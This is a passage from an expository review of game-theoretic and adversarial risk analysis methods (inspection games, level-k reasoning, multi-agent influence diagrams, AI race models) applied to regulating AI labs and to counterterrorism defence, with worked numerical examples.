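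In equilibrium, the theft rate is 50% under either penalty, while the inspection rate should fall from 83% to 20%. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| Penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (low penalty first) | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Low (high penalty first) | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
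| High (low penalty first) | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| High (high penalty first) | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

The higher penalty reduced inspection, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but by much less than the equilibrium requires. It also reduced theft, which should not have changed in equilibrium.

A forecast that holds inspection rates fixed does worse, however. At the rates observed under the low penalty, stealing was profitable on average, so perfectly calculating thieves would always have stolen. If the penalty rose to 25 and inspection rates stayed the same, they would never steal. The forecast is therefore a fall in stealing from 100% to zero. Stealing actually fell by about 20 percentage points, which is closer to the equilibrium prediction of no change.

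Rauhut and Junker then simulated players with varying amounts of randomness in their decisions. The simulation fitted the data best when about half of each decision was random. They conclude that penalties deter crime because people are imperfect strategists, which reverses the usual view that penalties deter criminals who act rationally.

A newer experiment found that enforcers did the opposite. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three, where one member could take money meant for the German Red Cross. An enforcer saw the penalty and then chose a detection probability between 25% and 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. Enforcers chose more detection at higher penalties when a participant had set the penalty, but not when a computer had drawn it at random.

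This does not refute Tsebelis, because the enforcers paid for detection and earned nothing from a catch. Anyone who paid for more than the minimum presumably cared about protecting the donation. But it suggests a risk in modeling a regulator's payoffs as costs and rewards alone. An official who sees a new penalty as a sign that the legislature takes a breach seriously may respond by inspecting more.

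The potential takers, who could see the penalty but not the detection probability, did not pick up the pattern. Their average expectation of detection hardly changed with the penalty. About a third expected more detection at higher penalties, and about a third expected less. Higher penalties still reduced taking. Takers and enforcers were not working from the same probabilities, as a common prior would have required.

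### When there are several equilibria

Harsanyi's side of the argument looks stronger in the inspection game because that game has only one equilibrium. Rios and Rios Insua point out that when a game has several, there may be no clear criterion for choosing among them. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection used two criteria. *Payoff dominance* favours the equilibrium that is better for everyone. In simple symmetric games, *risk dominance* favours the choice that does better if the other player is equally likely to make either choice. In the two-lab example without the tool, payoff dominance selects Careful and risk dominance selects Fast.

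The 1988 theory gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi dropped that criterion in a new theory in 1995. Since the leading advocate of deriving choices from rationality changed his mind about which equilibrium rational players reach, a modeller can hardly assume that the labs already know the answer.

Kadane and Larkey have the stronger argument here, because a government can put a probability on each equilibrium, using evidence such as how the labs behaved before earlier releases. Equilibrium analysis still helps by reducing the number of outcomes that need a probability and identifying those that a policy would remove.

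### Players who reason only a few steps ahead

Equilibrium also assumes that players reason about each other's reasoning without stopping after a few steps. In an experiment Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, people chose numbers from 0 to 100, and the prize went to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. Zero is the only equilibrium. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be 50, so the best reply is about 33. The best reply to 33 is 22, and repeating this step leads toward zero. First-round choices averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22.

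*Level-k* models use this pattern to predict choices. A level-0 player chooses without strategy, often at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, and a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1. Most people seem to stop after one or two steps.

In the inspection game, a level-1 lab expects an inspection half the time and complies. A level-2 lab expects a level-1 regulator, who inspects, so it complies too. A level-2 regulator expects a level-1 lab to comply, so it does not inspect. A level-3 lab expects this and breaks the rule. If a regulator thinks that 70% of labs reason one or two steps ahead and 30% reason three, it should assign a 30% probability to a breach and inspect. This is Kadane and Larkey's method, with a probability based on evidence about people. But the evidence concerns how people reason about one another, and Harsanyi wanted to keep that reasoning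 in the analysis.

Level-k reasoning also suggests why penalties work better than Tsebelis predicted. Suppose the penalty were only 3. A level-1 lab would expect a breach to bring 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, and would break the rule. Doubling the penalty to 6 lowers this to −1, and the lab complies. It responds to its own payoffs because it has not considered that the regulator might inspect less when the penalty rises.

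The weak point is level 0, because the predictions for every higher level depend on what the modeller assumes there. A lab that starts from "regulators never inspect" reaches different answers from one that starts from an even chance of inspection. It is also unclear how far results from students carry over to firms. People reason further when more money is at stake, and a lab with lawyers and policy staff may go several steps further than a student who could win a few euros. But a regulator has few labs to study, and would find it hard to tell a level-3 lab from a level-1 lab with unusual beliefs.

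### Probabilities for one's own choice

So far the dispute has been about probabilities for someone else's choice, but there is also a dispute about probabilities for one's own. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should not assign probabilities to the options the decision-maker is choosing between. Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

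One of their arguments concerns bets. On the subjective view, the odds at which a person would bet on an event show how probable they think it is. But someone offered a bet on their own next act can win by choosing the act that pays. A large enough stake changes what they do, so the odds they accept reflect what they want to do rather than how likely they thought it was.

Levi also argued from the idea of an option. Suppose a person is certain that they will choose rationally and certain which option is best. They are then certain not to choose the others, so the others are no longer open and there is nothing left to deliberate about. A simpler argument is that a person doesn't need probabilities for their own choices in order to decide, because expected value compares what would follow from each option, regardless of how likely the person is to choose it.

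James Joyce, in 2002, and Alan Hájek, in the 2016 paper *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, defended assigning probabilities to one's own choices while deliberating. Their side holds that the betting argument shows only that bets measure this kind of belief poorly, because a bet can change the belief it is meant to measure, as a hot thermometer warms a drop of water. People also have evidence about themselves. Someone who has ordered dessert on 19 of the last 20 visits can reasonably think another dessert likely while still reading the menu. Levi's argument also requires certainty about the choice, and a person who is only 95% sure of ordering dessert still has the option of not ordering it.

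The replies seem right about what people can believe, but they give much weaker support to the claim that the probability should influence the choice. The diner may use the probability to decide whether to bring more cash, but it is not a reason to order the dessert.

The event-tree model gives a law on AI safety a 40% probability of passing. If a government reading the model can decide the matter itself, that figure gives it no reason to support or oppose the law, even if 40% is an excellent forecast based on how often similar governments have passed similar laws.

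Few governments decide such things alone, though. A minister chooses whether to introduce a bill, parliament chooses whether to pass it, and a later government may repeal it. For the minister, introducing the bill is a decision node, while the vote and the repeal are chance nodes. Levi and Spohn's arguments about the minister's own choice don't change that. The 40% combines all three choices in one number. A more useful model would give the minister the probability that the law passes *if* the minister introduces the bill.

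The model should also include the labs' expectations about the government. In the inspection game, the lab decides by comparing its own probability of an inspection with 20%. A regulator that estimates the lab's probability is estimating somebody else's belief rather than predicting its own choice, which Levi and Spohn have no reason to forbid. The lab's belief can easily differ from the actual inspection rate. Among Friehe and colleagues' participants, enforcers raised detection along with the penalty, and the potential takers did not notice. A regulator that hires more inspectors should therefore not enter its new inspection rate as the lab's expectation unless it has told the lab and has reason to think the lab believes it.

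## Influence diagrams with several actors, and adversarial risk analysis

A regulator can include the labs' responses in its risk model in several ways. It can ask experts how the labs would react to each policy and enter the answers as probabilities. It can build a diagram in which every actor makes decisions, and solve for all their choices together. Or it can keep itself as the only decision-maker and calculate the probabilities of the labs' actions from what it thinks they might want.

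### One decision-maker

The smallest change to an ordinary risk model is to make only the client's choice a decision node. The other actors stay chance nodes, with one row of probabilities for each of the client's options, such as racing with the safety tool and racing without it.

Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016), in *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, use this structure for attacks on airliners with shoulder-fired missiles or rocket-propelled grenades. They assume the defender acts rationally but don't assume this of the attackers, whose choices they model as probabilities conditional on the defence. If the defender fits aircraft with devices against infrared-guided missiles, an attacker may give up or switch weapons. The defences were so expensive that doing nothing was the best option for a large range of inputs. If attacks were likely and very harmful, combining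 these devices with control of the airport's perimeter was best.

Unlike the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, this model lets attackers respond to defences. It does so without modelling their aims, so experts have to supply the whole response. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, also warn that terrorists may not know about a new defence, or may not change their plans because of it. They suggest showing decision-makers the reassessed risk alongside the original one. A government considering the safety tool could likewise see that the risk is 7% if the labs do not respond and 15% if they respond fully.

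### Several decision-makers in one diagram

Koller and Milch's *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001) extends the influence diagram to several actors. In a *multi-agent influence diagram*, each actor has its own decision nodes and value nodes, and a *decision rule* (Everitt and colleagues call this a policy) for each decision. Solving the diagram means finding decision rules that form an equilibrium. According to *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014), every such diagram has at least one equilibrium.

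Koller and Milch's main contribution is a way to find which decisions a modeller must solve together. In their example, Alice wants to build a patio with a view of the ocean, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks the view. She can poison the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Before Alice decides whether to build the patio, she sees whether the doctor came.

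Bob doesn't need to know how likely Alice was to use poison, because he can see the tree's condition. But Alice needs to know when Bob would call the doctor, because that affects whether the poison would work. The modeller can therefore solve Bob's decision first, then the patio decision, and finally the poisoning decision. Koller and Milch call this dependence *strategic relevance*. Bob's decision is relevant to Alice's if a change in his rule could change which rule is best for her. They give a test that finds every possible case of strategic relevance from the diagram's arrows alone.

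The two-lab example has three decision nodes, one for the government's funding and one for each lab's speed. The labs see whether the government has funded the tool, so they do not need to know its decision rule. But each lab needs to know the other's rule, and the government needs to know both. The modeller solves the labs' choices together, once with the tool and once without, and then solves the government's choice.

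This order fails if the government knows something that the labs do not. Suppose it funds the tool only when a secret test shows that new systems are dangerous. The labs can then learn something about the danger from the funding, but only if they know the government's rule. Koller and Milch describe a card game with the same feature, where a player who sees an opponent's bet has to know how the opponent bets on good and bad cards. The modeller would have to solve all three decisions together.

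Splitting a game into parts can greatly reduce the computation needed to solve it. Koller and Milch tested their method on a game in which landowners along a new road each choose what to build given what their neighbours build. With four plots, a standard table of everyone's strategies would have more than 10²⁷ entries. Their method solved one pair of facing plots at a time and took about an hour and 21 minutes for 34 plots. But the savings depend on the problem. If some choices exist only after certain earlier ones, as when a ban removes a lab's decision about release, a simple version of the diagram can be much larger than a game tree.

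*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) extends the test to chance nodes, showing how to tell from the arrows whether the probabilities at a chance node could affect an actor's best rule. A risk modeller could use this to list which numbers, such as the danger of fast work, would require solving the labs' decisions again if they were revised. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) describes how to use the same relationships to find parts of a game that a modeller can solve independently.

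### Causal games and feedback over time

A *causal game* is a multi-agent influence diagram whose arrows represent causes, so a modeller can use it to predict what happens when someone sets a variable. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) gives a deterrence example in which one side chooses how explicit a warning to send, and the other side's choice of whether to attack becomes a decision node. The game has eight equilibria. In one of them, the first side sends an explicit warning when its capabilities are strong and a vague one when they are not. The paper calculates the effect of an intervention after selecting one equilibrium, so a client would also want to know whether the effect is similar in the other seven.

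Hammond and colleagues, who developed causal games, build on Koller and Milch's definition. The diagrams are still in use; *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses them to analyse AI agents that learn alongside one another.

Labs and governments keep responding to each other. A modeller can represent this by unrolling the diagram into time slices, as in a Bayesian network, with a new node for each actor every year. The modeller solves the last year first and works backwards, because the actors consider later years when they choose.

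Decision nodes make a model much harder to solve than chance nodes do. Koller and Milch's proof that their method finds an equilibrium assumes that actors never forget what they have seen and done. Suppose two labs and a government each make one yes-or-no choice a year and see all the earlier choices. In the second year, each actor's rule must cover eight possible histories. In the fifth year, it must cover 8⁴, or 4,096. If the modeller assumes that everyone looks back only one year, the rule never has to cover more than eight, but the proof no longer applies. The assumption could be realistic for some actors, since a ministry that has lost its experienced staff may not remember earlier years.

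### How adversarial risk analysis works

A multi-agent influence diagram usually keeps the demanding assumptions of equilibrium analysis about what the actors know. Some versions of game theory relax the requirement for shared probabilities, but *Insider threat modeling* (2019) reports that they have not caught on. In 2009 David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis, which solves the problem for the client alone. It gives the other actor's choice a subjective probability, as Kadane and Larkey recommended, and adds a procedure for working that probability out:

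1. Draw the client's influence diagram. The other actor's choice is a chance node, and its table is empty for now.
2. Draw the other actor's influence diagram as the client understands it. In this diagram the other actor's choice is the decision node.
3. Put a probability distribution on each thing the client does not know about the other actor, including its aims and its beliefs.
4. Draw one value from each distribution and find the other actor's best choice for each of the client's options.
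5. Repeat this thousands of times and use the frequencies to fill in the empty table.
6. Solve the client's diagram.

If *d* is the client's choice and *a* is the other actor's, the fifth step is

P(*a* | *d*) ≈ number of samples in which *a* is the best choice, given *d* ÷ total number of samples

Rios and Rios Insua illustrate the method with an invented case. The Department of Homeland Security is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. Terrorists, who don't know what the Department has chosen, are deciding whether to attempt a hijacking. The Department thinks a hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without them. It also thinks there is an 80% chance that the terrorists can analyse its decision, and a 20% chance that they are a group whose analysis it knows nothing about.

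In 10,000 simulated cases, the more analytical group attempts a hijacking 84% of the time and the other group 39% of the time, for a weighted average of 75%. On the Department's scale, where 100 is the best outcome, using marshals scores 74.0 and not using them scores 45.9. In this example, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%. Both groups' probabilities exceed this, so the Department should use marshals whichever group it faces.

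Rios and Rios Insua contrast their method with an earlier one by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, who made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected value for the attacker. Under that rule, a lab that would get 45 points from Careful and 43.5 from Fast would choose Fast 49% of the time. Rios and Rios Insua correctly object that a rational attacker would always choose the best option. But Rauhut and Junker's thieves and inspectors behaved as if about half of each decision was random, so allowing for some error may improve the forecast.

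### The two-lab example with an unknown loss

In the original example, each lab loses 50 points in a catastrophe. Suppose the regulator does not know this figure and considers every value from 0 to 400 equally likely, while the labs know it and it is the same for both. Because the labs are playing against each other, the regulator has to solve a small game for each sampled value. It assumes that the labs stay Careful whenever that is an equilibrium.

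If *L* is the loss, two Careful labs each get 47.5 − 0.05*L*. A lab that is Fast when its rival is Careful gets 56 − 0.25*L* without the tool and 68 − 0.13*L* with it. Both labs therefore stay Careful if *L* is at least 42.5 without the tool, or at least 256.25 with it.

Suppose that the first five samples are 20, 90, 180, 270 and 350. Without the tool, the labs race only in the case of 20, or one time in five. With it, they also race at 90 and 180, or three times in five. With more samples, the frequencies settle at 42.5 ÷ 400 = 0.106 without the tool and 256.25 ÷ 400 = 0.641 with it. These figures go into the regulator's table for racing:

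- risk without the tool: 0.106 × 0.3 + 0.894 × 0.05 = 7.7%
- risk with the tool: 0.641 × 0.15 + 0.359 × 0.05 = 11.4%

The tool still increases the risk, but by less than in the game with a known loss, where it raises the risk for two Careful labs from 5% to 15%. Uncertainty about the loss also removes the sudden jump in that game, where a weak tool that cuts the danger of fast work only to 0.28 gives a risk of 28%. When the loss is unknown, the same tool gives a risk of 8.2%, because it changes the labs' choice only for a narrow range of losses.

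For stronger tools, each percentage point cut from the danger of fast work raises the total risk by a quarter of a point, until the danger falls to about 12%. At that point the labs race whatever their loss, so further improvements reduce the total risk. The tool makes the world safer than before only if the danger of fast work falls below 7.7%.

### Which assumptions matter

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) separates three kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is about what happens once everyone has chosen, such as whether a Fast winner's system causes a catastrophe. *Epistemic* uncertainty is about the other actor's aims, beliefs and resources, such as the labs' loss. *Concept* uncertainty is about how the other actor makes decisions. According to *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2016), an opponent might act at random,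 look for an equilibrium or reason a few steps ahead, among other possibilities.

So far the regulator has put a distribution only on the labs' loss. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Racing without the tool | Racing with the tool | Risk without the tool | Risk with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original assumptions | 10.6% | 64.1% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
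| Loss is between 0 and 1,000 | 4.3% | 25.6% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Loss is between 0 and 100 | 42.5% | 100% | 15.6% | 15.0% |
| Labs race whenever that is an equilibrium | 80% | 100% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Labs think fast work is half as dangerous as it is | 64.1% | 100% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

The tool increases the risk for any upper limit on the loss above about 106 points, so the regulator does not need to know that limit precisely. How the labs choose when either equilibrium is possible matters more. If they race in more than about 27% of those cases, the tool reduces the risk. Research into the labs' losses would not settle how they choose, and a regulator that sampled only the loss would get an answer that looks precise but omits most of the uncertainty.

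The last row of the table concerns the labs' beliefs. Labs that underestimate the danger are likely to race anyway, so the tool makes them safer and changes their behaviour less. Adversarial risk analysis can represent this because it keeps the client's probabilities separate from the other actor's. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller's *In the Opponent's Shoes* criticises counterterrorism models for assuming that attackers judge their chances objectively. It concludes that terrorists respond to incentives, for instance by switching targets when security improves, but have only limited rationality. A modeller could make the same mistake by giving labs the regulator's estimate of the danger.

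### When the other actor models the client

The labs in this example see whether the government has funded the tool, so they need not predict its decision. The lab in the inspection game, however, must choose without knowing whether the regulator will inspect. To predict the lab's choice, the regulator must estimate how likely the lab thinks an inspection is. That depends on what the lab thinks the regulator believes about the lab, and so on without end.

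Game theory stops this regress by assuming that the actors' beliefs are common knowledge. Rios and Rios Insua instead continue it until the client has no more information to use. They then use a vague distribution, such as one that treats all probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and check whether the recommendation depends on that distribution.

In the inspection game, it can. Suppose the regulator thinks the lab's gain from a breach is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8 points, and the penalty is still 10. The lab breaks the rule if its gain is more than 10 times the probability it assigns to an inspection. If the regulator has no idea what that probability is and uses the vague distribution, the chance of a breach is 40%, which is above the break-even point of 25%, so the regulator should inspect.

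Now suppose the regulator goes one step further and assumes that the lab knows about the 25% break-even point but not how likely the regulator thinks a breach is. If the lab uses the vague distribution for that belief, it puts the probability of an inspection at 75%. It then breaks the rule only if its gain is above 7.5 points. The probability of that is about 6%, so the regulator should not inspect. Before relying on either answer, the regulator would need evidence about how this lab forecasts inspections.

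### Comparing the methods on the same problem

American customs officials have installed radiation sensors at ports because terrorists might smuggle nuclear or radiological material in shipping containers. Merrick and McLay's *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?* explains that earlier studies had found better sensors might not be worthwhile, because delays from false alarms cost more than the reduction in risk was worth. The value of screening also depends on whether smugglers would respond to it.

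In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Jason Merrick and Gregory Parnell used container screening to compare event trees, Bayesian networks, influence diagrams, decision trees, game theory and combined methods. They found that judging the probabilities of an attacker's choices directly was complex, particularly when the attacker adapts to the defence. Adversarial risk analysis and a related method helped by breaking this judgment into smaller ones, and both showed explicitly how the attacker adapted and how the risk shifted as a result. This supports using them to compare defences, although their estimates of the size of the shift could still be wrong.

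Gil and Parra-Arnau (2019), in *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, compared adversarial risk analysis with standard game theory. In their problem, a security agency is deciding whether to supplement its human investigators with software that flags suspicious visitors to certain websites. Adversarial risk analysis generally led to more cautious advice about using the software, so the choice of method can affect what the agency is advised to do.

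| Method | What the client needs to know about the others | What the calculation involves | Effect of an error about their payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence diagram with one decision-maker | The probability of each of their choices, for every option the client has | Comparing the client's options | No direct effect, but the experts' probabilities may be wrong for the same reason |
| Multi-agent influence diagram | Their payoffs and probabilities, which are usually common knowledge | Finding one or more equilibria | May switch the answer from one equilibrium to another |
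| Adversarial risk analysis | Distributions for their payoffs and beliefs, and an account of how they decide | Solving their problem for thousands of samples | Small if the distribution covers the true value, potentially large if it does not |

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether adversarial risk analysis takes more computing than game theory. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) describes it as relatively easy because it does not look for an equilibrium for all the players. Gil and Parra-Arnau found that it takes more computing than game theory, while Banks and colleagues consider the two comparable. The answer probably depends on how hard the equilibrium is to find and how many levels of reasoning the client includes. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) reports that no general-purpose algorithm is known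 for the complicated models it studies, but a spreadsheet is enough for a model of two labs and one tool.

Errors in the payoffs are likely to matter more than computing time. Suppose the regulator assumes a loss of 50 points but the true figure is 40. The game then allows both labs to be Careful without the tool, with a risk of 5%, although they would actually race, with a risk of 30%. The distribution from 0 to 400 includes a loss of 40, but it leaves out a loss of 500. If that were the true figure, the labs would stay Careful with or without the tool under the regulator's assumption about how they choose, and the 64% probability of racing would be badly wrong. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* proposes robust optimisation for cases where the usual assumptions about rationality fail. A regulator can also work out which losses would change its decision and look for evidence about them,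 such as how much of a lab's value its owners would lose after a serious accident.

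## Game models of AI racing, regulation and security spending

Adversarial risk analysis is done for one client and estimates what everyone else will do. Researchers have also built games in which every lab or state in an AI race makes its own choices, and worked out which combinations of choices would be stable. Such a game can show the direction of a policy's effect on the race, but that direction often depends on a single assumption, and several well-known models support opposite policies.

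### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.

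A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, even its own. Each of *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

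*s* × *e* ÷ µ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With µ = 1, two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Maximum capability and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
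| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. A leader with a large lead can take full precautions, but one that is only 0.1 ahead of a bitter enemy accepts a 90% risk of disaster. Teams that don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, take fewer risks because they can't discover that they are weak or that the race is close.

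In a risk model with a fixed probability of cutting corners, a government rule requiring labs to publish their capabilities would not change the risk. In the game, the rule raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the top row and lowers it from 56% to 42% in the bottom row. A modeller could add an arrow from disclosure to corner-cutting, but without an account of what the teams want, they wouldn't know whether disclosure should raise or lower the probability.

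Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

These results assume that every team knows how hostile the others are and how capabilities vary, and that the team with the best score always wins. They also assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success, so teams that feared extinction more than defeat would take more care than the model predicts.

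### Luck and laggards

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the best score always wins. In their version, which has two states, luck also plays a part:

probability that the leader wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.5 gives a 73% chance of winning if *m* is 2 and a 99% chance if *m* is 10.

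This change can reverse the advice about disclosure. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above 6. Public information leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but to cut their precautions if they learn they are close. At lower *m*, luck matters more and even close rivals gain little from cutting precautions, so the first effect outweighs the second. It is still at least as safe for states not to know their own capability as to know it.

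A government that wanted to use this result would need to know *m*, which nobody can measure directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how sure researchers are about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and taking more risks. The example fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised enmity.

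Their basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In another version, the loser's precautions matter too. When both states' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows its capability, the equilibrium safety level falls by half. Each state's caution still slows it down as much as before, but now controls only half of the danger. This version seems closer to the current AI industry, where several labs test and release powerful systems.

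The gap between rivals has a different effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe. States in the model choose when to deploy a technology, and can do so before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard will deploy an unsafe version while it is behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

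In the public-information version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap always makes the race safer. A government that relied on this model might restrict chip exports to hold a rival back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the same policy could turn an equal competitor into a desperate one. The two models differ on whether a state that has fallen behind can still gamble on deploying first. Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can lead states to take more risks, as in the two-lab example.

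### When regulation helps and when it harms

The players in these games calculate their best responses. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players reason less and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

In this model, developers race through a fixed number of rounds towards a large prize and share a smaller market income in each round. Safe developers pay for precautions, while Unsafe ones skip them and move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. An Unsafe developer may also be found out in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round. Some developers start Safe and then copy their rival's last move, but including them doesn't change the overall result.

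In a short race, the prize matters far more than the market income. Suppose that Unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and that the prize is worth 100 points per round to a Safe winner. Ignoring the market income, the payoffs per round are:

| Chance of a setback | Both Safe | One Unsafe, one Safe | Both Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50 each | Unsafe 120, Safe 0 | 60 each |
| 60% | 50 each | Unsafe 60, Safe 0 | 30 each |
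| 90% | 50 each | Unsafe 15, Safe 0 | 7.5 each |

If *s* is the speed of an Unsafe developer, two Safe developers do better than two Unsafe ones when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33% for *s* = 1.5. But Safe becomes the more common strategy only above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%, which is also where it becomes risk-dominant in Harsanyi and Selten's sense.

Regulation therefore helps between 33% and 78%, where developers would be better off playing Safe but drift towards Unsafe. Above 78%, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation has no effect, because developers play Safe anyway. Below 33%, regulation makes developers worse off by slowing them down. A chance node with a fixed share of unsafe developers would show the same benefit from regulation in all three ranges, or none in any.

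Both conclusions against regulation need some care. At 90%, Unsafe is still the best response to an Unsafe rival, earning 7.5 points where Safe earns 0, so there are two equilibria. Developers in the model tend towards the Safe one because they occasionally experiment and then copy success. If real labs were stuck in the Unsafe equilibrium, a rule that got them out would help a great deal.

When each Unsafe developer has a 20% chance of a setback, two Unsafe developers together earn 20 points more than two Safe ones. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when the racers share the damage from a setback. But a regulator would also count harm to people outside the race. Two Unsafe developers have an average of 0.4 setbacks in total, so two Safe developers would be better overall if each setback did more than 50 points of harm to the public.

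The length of the race can by itself reverse the model's advice. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a setback and a 30% chance of exposure in each round. These odds justify restraining Unsafe developers in a short race. In a very long race, market income matters more than the prize. If the market is worth 4 points per round and precautions cost 1, two Safe developers earn 1 point each per round and two Unsafe ones earn 1.09 each. Safe behaviour still spreads, because an Unsafe developer loses the whole market to its rival when it is exposed. Han and colleagues would therefore encourage developers to take more risks in a very long race. A regulator using this model would have to know how far away the prize was, and experts disagree widely about that.

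It is also unclear whom the developers would copy. In the simulations, 100 players can observe which strategies succeed. Only a few labs are at the frontier, and if the prize is lasting supremacy, the race happens once. Copying is more plausible for ordinary AI products, where companies compete repeatedly.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* compares an evolutionary model with people's behaviour in a laboratory race. The model has four strategies, two of them conditional, and it reproduced how participants' behaviour changed across maximum private risks of 10%, 60% and 90%.

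The results also depend on which developers compete with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same game on networks. When every developer had four neighbours on a grid, the results barely changed. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour and the need for regulation both fell sharply. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could influence the whole population by targeting a few participants.

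### States that can pause

Some researchers used models in 2025 and 2026 to study whether rival states could stop racing altogether. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make it safe. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured relative to the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1. Unlike in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a catastrophe can be far worse than losing to a rival.

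A simplified version with invented odds shows how the harm from a catastrophe affects the choice to race. Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or neither does. If only one races, it has an 80% chance of winning. The loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe harms both.

| | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from racing | Pausing is better if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
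| Rival pauses | 0.5 | 0.68 − 0.12*C* | *C* is above 1.5 |
| Rival races | 0.2 − 0.12*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* | *C* is above 7.5 |

If *C* is below 1.5, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If it is above 7.5, both pause, whatever they expect of each other (Safe Harmony). In between, each wants to do what the other does (Trust). Roussel and colleagues also find a fourth situation, Subversion, in which a state that is well ahead pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

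A modeller who assigned a pause a fixed 10% probability would miss the effect of new evidence about the danger. In the example, raising *C* from 1 to 2 makes a joint pause possible, but raising it from 2 to 7 does not change the set of equilibria. In the Trust range, the modeller still needs to estimate how likely the states are to reach each equilibrium.

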